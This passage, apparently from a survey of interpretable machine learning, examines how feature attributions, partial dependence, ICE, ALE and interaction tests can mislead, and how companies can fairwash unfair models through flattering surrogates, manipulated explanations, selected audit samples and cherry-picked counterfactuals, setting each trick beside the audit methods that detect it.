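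Their main example is

y = x₁ + x₂ + √6 x₁x₂,

with normal features of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 3 and the product term has variance 7.5, for a total of 10.5. Given x₁ alone, the outcome averages 1.5x₁ + (√6/2)x₁², which has variance 2.25 + 3 = 5.25. Each feature alone therefore explains exactly half of the variance, and the two together explain all of it.

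This looks like a model with no interaction and no dependence, but it has both. The best additive curves can reproduce 4.8 of the product term's variance of 7.5, the 64 per cent calculated earlier for this correlation. The remaining 2.7 is the interaction. The dependence term is also 2.7, of which 0.74 comes from the features' ability to predict each other's curves and 1.96 from the covariance. As shares of the total variance, the interaction adds 0.26 and dependence removes 0.07 + 0.19 = 0.26, so the two cancel.

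The plain sum y = x₁ + x₂ with independent features matches the other formula in the predictive power of every subset of features: 0 for none, one half for each alone and 1 for both. Any importance score calculated from these figures, including LOCO, is therefore the same for both formulas. But raising x₁ by one always raises the plain sum by one, while in the other formula it changes the outcome by 1 + 2.45x₂, which is negative when x₂ is below −0.41.

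Features can also explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately without interacting, as the two sensors did in the suppressor example. In another of their examples, a student gains 4 exam points for doing homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who do the homework attend. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because attenders and non-attenders both average 3 points. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance in points, and the two together explain 3. The extra 0.75 comes entirely from the negative correlation between homework and attendance.

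In data on 6,496 wines, König and colleagues found that residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores for predicting quality, mostly because of how it combined with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which cancel out unless the model has both features. Citric acid was among the best predictors on its own but had a LOCO score near zero, because other features supplied the same information. For Californian house prices, the high scores of latitude and longitude came mostly from interactions. König and colleagues estimated these results with explainable boosting machines, so any interaction that those models missed would not appear.

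### What one score implies about changing a feature

People often use attributions to decide what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail even without interactions. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over a chosen baseline distribution.
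- It is linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's score depends only on that feature's own curve.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish between two behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling as one feature increases. It assumes that the feature can vary beyond this neighbourhood, that the baseline distribution includes values there, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, as moderately large neural networks can. Under these assumptions, no test based only on the scores has a better guarantee than random guessing. The test's guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its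 worst-case rate of false alarms.

In the proof's one-feature case, the score is the output at x minus the average output. We can keep the curve fixed near x and raise or lower it elsewhere, which changes the average and therefore the score. This lets us give any score to a curve that rises at x, and the same score to one that falls at x.

This is consistent with the result that Shapley values recover additive models. Scores for many inputs trace a feature's curve, but a single score gives only the curve's height at one point, not its slope. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have both of the properties above, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

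Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, and to finding spurious features, such as checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The function x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ shows why this inference is unsafe.

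A worst-case theorem does not show how often real models cause trouble, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image-based, and compared the scores with the models' responses to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

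The recourse experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it appears. It treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model with a positive weight, the score is negative whenever the feature is below average, so this rule would do little better than guessing on a model that SHAP describes perfectly. The same flaw could explain why integrated gradients did worse with an average baseline than with a baseline of minimum values, since no input can fall below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published applications read scores this way, so the experiment is still a fair test of how people use them.

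Their own suggestion is to define the task precisely and query the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, we can change the feature many times and see whether the output moves. This needs a limit on how steeply the model can change. For one feature, n random queries detect a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is the maximum slope. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 92 per cent. For ten features that may all vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions. A few queries are enough for the product and the sum at the start of this section.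 Setting x₁ to 0 distinguishes them immediately, although their scores are identical.

### Tests on real and artificial models

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.96 probability of survival. The researchers explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down (which adds the features in one chosen order).

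| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down (order: sex, class, age) | Break Down (order: sex, age, class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |

Second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 points if his age is unknown and raises them by 48 points once it is known. The difference of 55 points is an interaction between age and class. SHAP averages over all six orders in which the three features can be revealed and reports separate benefits from age and class, so a reader can't tell from the scores that the benefit of second class depends on his being a child. LIME's numbers are relative weights, so only their signs can be compared with SHAP's, and the signs differ for all three features.

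Gosiewska and Biecek then looked for interactions in 5,600 predictions from 28 datasets, using four models per dataset. They report that about 71 per cent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 36 per cent. The figure was 51 per cent for random forests and 15 per cent for boosted trees with one split each. Those one-split models cannot contain interactions on the scale where the trees' outputs are added. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlated features for the interactions detected in them. Another possible cause is that such classifiers usually add up log-odds, so their probabilities do contain interactions.

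Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five explanation methods on 2,000 artificial formulas and on models of real data, all with known terms. On the real tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003 and LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95, where 0 means the scores point in exactly the right direction. On the artificial formulas, every method did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

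SHAP's near-perfect results show how accurately the software approximates Shapley values, not whether a reader could discover an interaction. When features interacted, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the features' scores before comparing the total with the true contribution. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), any scores that sum to 6 would pass, such as 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 100 and −94. Exact interventional Shapley values always pass, because the scores of an interacting group must add up to the group's contribution. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features, predictably did worse than the ordinary version because its scores are observational, and observational scores don't recover an additive model when features are correlated.

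Newer methods designed to separate interactions need the same scrutiny. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, criticises SHAP and LIME for absorbing interactions and proposes reporting "pure" main effects alongside pair effects. Oh defines a feature's main effect as the average drop in output when we replace its value with random values from the data. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with independent, zero-mean features, each feature has a main effect of 6. Replacing both features also lowers the output by 6 on average, so subtracting the two main effects gives a pair effect of 6 − 12 = −6. Oh interprets a negative pair effect as one feature restraining the other. A user would conclude that this function has two strong separate effects that partly cancel, when it has no separate effects.

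## Average effect curves that conceal opposite effects

A feature's score for one prediction doesn't show how the output would change at other values of that feature. A partial dependence plot does, by averaging over all cases. To draw one for feature j of a model f, we choose a value v, enter it for every case in the data, leave each case's other features as they are, and average the model's outputs:

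PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, the other features of case i), summing over the n cases.

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. In an additive model, the curve has the same shape as the feature's shape function, because the other terms contribute the same amount at every v. If the feature interacts with others, averaging can hide its effect completely.

Suppose f = x₁ · s, where s is +1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half, regardless of x₁. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by one in the first half and lowers it by one in the second. If x₁ is set to v for every case, the mean output is ½v − ½v = 0, so the partial dependence plot is flat. The plot is correct as an average, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model ignores x₁, even though x₁ affects the output in every case.

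### One curve per case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the curves before averaging them. Each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the output for one case as the feature varies. For x₁ · s, the plot contains a rising line and a falling line that cross at zero. In one of their simulations, the effect of x₂ had a slope of +5 or −5 depending on the sign of x₃. After they trained boosted trees on 1,000 cases, the partial dependence plot for x₂ suggested no meaningful effect, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

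In a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of a district's homes was almost flat. The curves for individual districts, shifted to start from the same point, spread out in both directions, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall in the others.

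ICE curves can also be used to check for additivity. If a feature has no interactions in the model, all its curves have the same shape and differ only in height. A partial dependence plot can't show this, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average. But colouring the curves by number of rooms helps only if the analyst already suspects that this feature is part of an interaction. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) also points out that in large datasets the curves cover each other.

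### Averages over cases that never occur

Both kinds of plot substitute every value of a feature into every case, even when the resulting combination is impossible. With health records, for example, Britton notes that the calculation would include predictions for children who are six feet tall. These predictions are unreliable, as they are in interventional Shapley values, but they count as much in the average as realistic ones.

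*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how much a partial dependence curve can be distorted by predictions made where there are no data. In 200 simulated cases, x₁ and x₂ were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂², with no interaction. The partial dependence curve of a regression tree was much too high at small values of x₁, because it included predictions for small x₁ combined with large x₂, a combination absent from the data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The networks explained about 97 per cent of the variance in cross-validation, close to the maximum possible, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation did not reveal these errors because the held-out cases came from the same narrow band as the training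 cases.

### Accumulated local effects

One way to stay within the data is to average the outputs only for cases where x₁ really is close to v. In Apley's example this gives roughly v + v², which wrongly includes the effect of x₂ in the curve for x₁. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by averaging changes in the output:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20.
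2. For each case in an interval, calculate the model's output with the feature at the upper edge and at the lower edge, keeping the other features as recorded, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one containing v, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

In the example, x₂² is the same at both edges, so it cancels. The calculation also stays close to the data, because it moves each case only within its own interval. Apley's ALE curves were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 sets of networks and data.

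But step 3 still averages over cases. For x₁ · s, half the differences in each interval are positive and half are negative by the same amount, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence plot.

With correlated features, an ALE curve can even have a shape that no case follows. In the x₁x₂ example, with jointly normal features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the output for any single case changes with x₁ along a straight line of slope x₂. Among cases where x₁ = z, the average slope is rz, and accumulating these slopes gives the curve (r/2)(x₁² − 1). (Apley gives the coefficient as r, but the integral of rz is rz²/2.) At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped with a coefficient of 0.45, close to the 0.50 of the best additive fit described earlier, while the partial dependence plot is flat. Apley advises against interpreting single-feature curves in isolation when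 interactions are strong.

### Testing for interaction with the H-statistic

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), partial dependence is the basis of a test for interaction, now known as Friedman's H-statistic. For features j and k,

H² = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ²,

where PDⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both features together, each function has mean zero, and the sums run over the cases. Without an interaction, the joint function equals the sum of the other two and H² is 0. For x₁ · s, with x₁ centred on zero, both single-feature curves are flat but the joint function is x₁ · s, so H² is 1. The statistic detects an interaction that neither curve shows.

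Correlation can distort H² even when we know the model's formula exactly. One example is −½(x₁ − x₂)², which equals x₁x₂ − ½x₁² − ½x₂², with the same normal features. The numerator of H² is the variance of x₁x₂, which is 1 + r², and the denominator is the variance of the whole formula, which is 2(1 − r)². H² is therefore 0.5 when the features are independent and about 90 when their correlation r is 0.9. At that correlation the features are nearly equal, so the separate curves and the interaction, though still large, cancel each other and the output hardly varies. Friedman and Popescu describe H² as a fraction of variance, but a fraction of variance cannot be 90. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the statistic can exceed 1 and that there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

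H can also mislead when features have almost no effect, because its denominator is then small. In a test in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H failed to pick out the true interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest, probably because a little fitted noise can be a large share of a tiny joint effect. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a version of H on the scale of the outcome that gives fewer false interactions, but warns that correlated features can still produce large values.

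H can also be large because the model has learned a false interaction from correlated features. To find out how large H would be without a real interaction, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model and create artificial outcomes by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions. They then retrain the full model on these outcomes and recalculate H. Repeating this gives the range of H values that noise and dependence between features can produce on their own, but each repetition requires training the model again.

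### Splitting the data where effects differ

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, look for groups of cases in which the individual curves agree. Their algorithm, GADGET, works as follows when it uses partial dependence:

1. Calculate every case's individual curve for each feature of interest, and shift each curve to have mean zero. Without this shift, differences in height due to other features would look like interactions.
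2. At each value of the feature, add up the squared distances between the individual curves and their average. The total over all values measures the spread of the curves.
3. Try splitting the cases at many thresholds of each candidate feature, recalculating the spread in both groups.
4. Keep the split with the smallest combined spread, and repeat within each group until further splits achieve little or the groups become too small.

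Each region then has its own average curve. For x₁ · s, a split on s separates the rising lines from the falling ones, so no spread remains within either group. A smooth interaction is harder to remove. If the model is x₁x₂ and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a split at zero removes three quarters of the spread in the curves for x₁. Halving each region removes three quarters of what is left. The regional curves are still approximations, and more regions are needed to make them more accurate.

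GADGET can also use ALE slopes or Shapley values, and Herbinger and colleagues compared these two versions with the partial dependence version as the correlation between features increased. The outcome was 3x₁ when x₃ was positive and −3x₁ otherwise, plus x₃ and noise, so the correct first split was on x₃. They trained neural networks on 1,000 cases and ran the experiment 30 times at each correlation between x₁ and x₃. At correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, every version always split on x₃ first. At 0.9, the ALE version did so in all 30 runs, the Shapley version in 29, and the partial dependence version in only 21.

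The networks' mean squared error at this correlation was 0.104, not far above the noise variance of 0.09, so they predicted well even when the explanation split on the wrong feature. With a GAM that included the correct interaction, the partial dependence version chose the correct feature in 29 runs, which suggests the errors came mainly from the networks' erratic outputs outside the data. ALE did worse in another simulation with five correct regions, where the partial dependence version typically found five and the ALE version found seven or nine.

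GADGET can also split on features that don't interact. In one test, x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, and only x₁ and x₂ interacted. When allowed to use any feature, GADGET also split on x₃ and sometimes on an irrelevant fourth feature. Herbinger and colleagues therefore shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model many times, and keep only features whose curves have more spread than these runs would produce. This excluded the two unwanted features every time. But shuffling removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so it is a less realistic comparison than Friedman and Popescu's artificial outcomes. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can exceed the intended rate when features are strongly dependent.

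### Models that are additive within regions

Any spread left within GADGET's regions is a gap between the explanation and the opaque model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* removes this gap by using the regional curves as the model. In a conditionally additive local model (CALM), each feature has several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. The bike-rental model described earlier is an example, with one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off.

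Training starts with an opaque model, by default XGBoost. For each feature whose individual curves have at least the median spread, the program searches for splits on other features that reduce the spread by at least 5 per cent. By default it allows two levels of splits, giving up to four curves per feature. Two interacting features often produce two sets of splits that express the same interaction, so the program keeps a set only if it explains at least one more percentage point of the variance in the opaque model's output. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data.

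The developers tested CALM on 24 datasets, counting a difference only if it exceeded the variation between test runs.

| Compared with | CALM better | No clear difference | CALM worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine without pair terms | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Explainable boosting machine with pair terms | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 6 | 15 |

Where XGBoost was more accurate than the purely additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap. CALM can express some three-feature interactions, which pair terms cannot, but it has to approximate smooth interactions in steps.

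Greater accuracy requires more curves. In the bike-rental model, one level of splits gives two curves for the hour and closes 43 per cent of the gap to XGBoost. Two levels give four curves and close 62 per cent, and three levels give eight curves and close 71 per cent. The developers concede that with eight curves, readers can no longer answer questions at a glance.

A single curve also may not show the full effect of changing its feature, because the change can switch another feature to a different curve. In the simplest bike-rental model, temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m. Moving from 6 to 7 a.m. adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change shown by the hour's own curve. The plot marks this jump with a dotted line and an arrow. With two levels of splits, one jump ranges from −159 to +63, so a reader can't tell whether it raises or lowers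 the prediction. The changes between 8 and 10 a.m. given earlier are exact because no other feature switches curves between those hours.

The regions can be uncertain. By default, CALM finds them from partial dependence, which led GADGET to the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs at a correlation of 0.9. The developers argue that distorted curves affect only the choice of regions, not the final fit, and recommend a variant of ALE when correlations are strong. When they retrained CALM on five overlapping parts of each dataset, it used the same splitting features all five times for 71 per cent of features. This figure includes features that never split, so agreement was probably lower among those that did. If a lender's data contained two closely correlated features, such as age and length of credit history, one version of the model might split the income curve by age and another by length of credit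 history. The reasons given to an applicant would then depend on which version the lender happened to train.

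## Fairwashing: explanations that make an unfair model look fair

The misleading explanations described so far mostly arise by accident. But if a company finds several explanations that fit its model about equally well, it can deliberately show the one that looks best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as giving people the false impression that a model respects an ethical value.

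The value is usually fairness between groups. Most studies measure it by the gap between the rates at which two groups, such as men and women, receive favourable decisions. A gap does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant ways. The measure is useful because anyone who knows each person's group and decision can calculate it, without knowing which decisions were correct.

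A company can hide its model's unfairness by explaining the model with a surrogate that looks fairer. It can also build a model that behaves differently on the inputs an auditor or an explanation program tries. Or it can leave the model unchanged and select which data or explanations outsiders see.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a lender whose model approves 400 of the men (50 per cent) and 60 of the women (30 per cent), a gap of 20 points. A surrogate makes the same decisions except that it approves 40 more women. It approves half of each group, so it shows no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 960 of the 1,000 applicants. A surrogate with 96 per cent fidelity can hide the gap because fidelity is averaged over all applicants, and the disagreements can all fall on one small group.

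Aïvodji and colleagues tried this with two random forests. One predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted re-offending from ProPublica's Florida records. Their surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. Among those with at most half the model's gap between groups, they chose the one with the highest fidelity. In the income task, the gap between men and women was 0.13 in the model and 0.058 in the surrogate, which matched 91 per cent of the model's decisions. In the re-offending task, the racial gap was 0.17 in the model and 0.080 in the surrogate, but the surrogate matched only 75 per cent of the model's decisions, so a careful auditor should reject it.

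The income surrogate also appeared fair when tested with FairML, a program that ranks features by their influence on a model. FairML ranked gender second in the random forest and last in the surrogate.

They also looked for surrogates that explained one decision at a time, including the decisions for 2,634 women whom the income model had classed as low earners. Each surrogate had to match the model's decision for that woman and show little or no gap among similar people. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found a gap-free surrogate for each woman. These conditions are easy to meet, because a rule that gives everyone the unfavourable decision would satisfy both.

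*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, used four datasets, four kinds of opaque model and four measures of unfairness. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the fidelity of logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the models they explained.

| Dataset | Groups | Gap in the opaque models | Fidelity of the surrogates |
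|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Credit-card default | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

The last row means little, since these models had almost no gap to hide. The marketing result may also be easier to achieve than it looks, because few customers accept such offers. When a model rarely predicts "yes", a rule that always predicts "no" has high fidelity and no gap.

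Surrogates tailored to one group of complainants generally also worked on people who were not used to build them, though the researchers had expected that they might fail. The trade-off between fidelity and unfairness was similar for both groups. An auditor who asked for an explanation of the decisions about a second group would therefore miss most of the manipulated surrogates.

Many surrogates, though not all, also fitted models they were not built to explain. In one census example, a surrogate matched 95 per cent of a neural network's decisions and between 93 and 95 per cent of those of three other models. But all four models were trained for the same task on the same data, so they probably made the same decisions about most people anyway.

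Since fidelity is a poor warning sign, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest searching all the high-fidelity surrogates, called the Rashomon set, for the least unfair one. If even that surrogate is nearly as unfair as the model, the company can't choose one that makes the model look much fairer. Unfairness varied more among the high-fidelity surrogates for census income than among those for COMPAS, so fairwashing was easier with the census data. The search requires only the model's decisions on a sample of people, but it measures the opportunity for fairwashing and can't show whether anyone has done it.

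### Comparing fidelity between groups

In the loan example, the surrogate agrees with the model on every man but on only 80 per cent of the women. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test based on this kind of difference, called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, the auditor calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approved (T) and how often it approves people the model rejected (F). The test flags a surrogate when these rates differ greatly between groups. In the example, T is 1 for both groups, while F is 0 for men and 40/140, or 0.29, for women.

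The auditor needs the complainants' data, their groups, the decisions they received and the surrogate's predictions, but not access to the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on logistic regressions and decision trees that imitated four kinds of opaque model, using COMPAS, census income and bank marketing data. The measured divergence between the groups could be more than 0.6 higher for a fairwashed surrogate than for an honest one.

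Their theory also shows why an honest surrogate can understate unfairness. If the model approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves

pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

When T and F are the same in both groups, the surrogate's gap is the model's gap multiplied by T − F. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the lender's 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points in the surrogate without any manipulation.

A surrogate for an unfair model can show all of its unfairness, because errors can cancel within each group, so their conclusion that it always hides some is too strong. Suppose a surrogate wrongly rejects 40 men and 6 women and wrongly approves the same numbers. It makes 92 errors but still approves 400 men and 60 women, so it reproduces the gap exactly. Its F is 0.10 for men and 0.04 for women, a small difference that counts against it in the test. The surrogate with equal rates hides 4 points of the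 gap but has no difference in F. FRAUD-Detect can find large distortions, but a low score does not guarantee that the surrogate's gap is accurate, and a raised score does not prove intent.

Ordinary explanation methods may also match a model's behavior more closely for some groups than for others. The 2022 paper *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* audits four common methods for these fidelity gaps.

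A company that knows about FRAUD-Detect can look for a surrogate that passes it. In the experiments of Shamsabadi and colleagues, the surrogates that passed still had gaps of more than 10 points. FRAUD-Detect therefore limits fairwashing but doesn't prevent it. The COMPAS models in the 2021 study had gaps of 24 to 28 points, so a surrogate with a gap of 11 points would hide more than half of the original gap.

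An auditor with this information can also calculate the model's own gap. The lender's approval rates are 50 and 30 per cent, whatever the surrogate shows. Shamsabadi and colleagues do not detect fairwashing by comparing the model's gap with the surrogate's, since honest surrogates also differ from their models. But the model's gap shows whether the lender treats the groups differently, which matters more to the applicants. The main weakness is the sample, because people who complain are not typical of all applicants.

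### Models that respond differently to explanation software

LIME and SHAP query a model on inputs that may not resemble any real person, so the model can discriminate in real decisions while returning neutral predictions on those inputs.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) made unfair models look fair under the then-standard versions of both tools. They used COMPAS records, 1,000 German loan applications and crime data for 1,994 American communities. Their models decided real cases by race alone, or by gender alone for the loans. They report that the explanations did not flag the decisive feature as important for any test case.

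The experiment is strong evidence against using these explanations to certify fairness, but a simpler check would have exposed the discrimination. A model that decides by gender alone gives every man one decision and every woman the other, which is obvious from a list of its real decisions.

Partial dependence plots can also be manipulated to hide a feature's effect. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, built a model of French car insurance claims in which the driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with another feature. They then changed the model's outputs for unrealistic cases. The plots for driver's age and vehicle value became almost flat, while nearly all the model's predictions for real customers stayed the same. The method also worked for age and race in the COMPAS data, where age had no correlation stronger than 0.58 with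 any other feature. In a simulation, it worked with correlations of 0.3 between six features.

In general, the closer a manipulated plot came to the desired shape, the more predictions for real people had to change. The manipulation should also be visible in individual (ICE) curves, since each person's curve would follow the original model near their own values and then change abruptly. Accumulated local effects should be harder to distort in this way because they use only small changes to real cases.

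Later work has produced defences for LIME and SHAP. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes one algorithm to detect a model that treats inputs from LIME or SHAP differently and another to protect the explanation. Both look for outputs that are unusual compared with those for the most similar inputs, and the researchers tested them on several real datasets. This kind of defence does not work against a flattering surrogate, because the model being explained can answer every query normally.

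### Replacing the model after the audit

Auditors can avoid explanation software and check a model's decisions directly, but the company might then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add if the new model had to match the old one only on the people the auditor checked. Their answer is at least

(N − B)/s,

or zero if this is negative. B is the number of people checked and s is the size of the larger group. N counts the people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely those it rejected in the favoured group and those it approved in the other.

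The lender rejected 400 men and approved 60 women, so N is 460. If the auditor checks 100 people, the company can add at least 360/800, or 45 points, to the original gap of 20, even if the auditor picks the most useful people to check. If the auditor picks 100 applicants at random, the company can expect to add about 72 points. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 460.

The calculation describes a company that wants the largest possible gap and can use any model, but real lenders rarely have a reason to reject every woman. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the added unfairness stayed below the theoretical figures. It shrank as the auditor checked more people but did not disappear. The result also assumes that nobody examines the new model's decisions. A regulator who kept collecting real decisions would see the gap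 widen.

Auditors can do better with information of their own. Verma and colleagues cite research in which an auditor's prior knowledge limits this kind of manipulation under certain conditions, but only if the knowledge is private, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can present a model that fits. The paper also mentions audits that bring in an external dataset to compare with the company's data. Both approaches need information that the company does not control, which may be harder to obtain than permission to query a model.

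### Samples that the company selects

Many audits rely on data from the company being audited. That data can distort a partial dependence plot even if the model never changes, because the plot averages the model's predictions over the other features in the dataset. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, altered those features in heart-disease data and measured how far the plot for age could move. On their scale, the average change was 2 for a linear model, 77 for boosted trees and 501 for a neural network.

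They conclude that complex models are more vulnerable, but a single decision tree, a fairly simple model, had the largest change, at 798. Interactions explain the pattern better than complexity does. In an additive model, changing the other features can raise or lower the curve for age but cannot change its shape. A plot that changes shape when the auditor uses different data is therefore a sign that the model contains interactions.

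Selected samples can also hide a gap in the decisions themselves. Regulators often use the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, and a common minimum is 0.8. The lender's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, so the lender would fail. It could pass by sending the auditor a sample with more of its successful female applicants.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested whether a supervisory authority with the full dataset could detect such samples. They trained a neural network on each of seven datasets, and all seven had ratios below 0.8. They then looked for samples with a higher ratio that still passed seven statistical tests of whether a sample represents the full data. The table gives the highest ratio reached without detection, for samples of 10 and 20 per cent of the data.

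| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (1994) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

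In four datasets, no undetected sample came close to the 0.8 threshold. The newer income and travel time datasets started near it, so a small distortion was enough. The fraud dataset started far below it, but only about 1 per cent of its cases are positive. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 positive cases, so replacing a few could change the ratio greatly.

These figures are for a company that knows which tests the authority will use, draws up to 100 samples at each step of the search, and submits the best one that passes. The larger the sample, the less the company could distort it without failing the tests. The tests easily detected samples in which the researchers had altered people's characteristics, but often missed those made by changing which real people were selected.

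Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and a combination of tests, because some manipulations pass one test but fail another. They also recommend that the company not choose the sample, which is simpler and probably more effective. If the auditor draws the sample at random from the full dataset, the company can deceive the auditor only by falsifying the dataset.

### Cherry-picked counterfactual explanations

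A counterfactual explanation describes a change to someone's details that would have changed the decision. There are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the one that changes only her gender.

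They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available under the ranking that the provider really uses. An auditor sees only the ranking that the provider discloses, and the provider can choose that ranking after seeing the options. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the changes that would have reversed her rejection:

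| Change | Features changed | Distance from her real details |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A bank that wants to avoid mentioning gender can say it minimises distance instead of the number of changes. Both criteria are standard, and the second explanation has a slightly smaller distance.

How much an auditor can detect depends on access. An auditor with full access has the model, the program that generates explanations, its random settings and the stated ranking, and can recalculate every explanation. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, ten cases were enough to expose it. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, none of the first ten cases contradicted the claim,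 but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would find no contradiction 43 per cent of the time.

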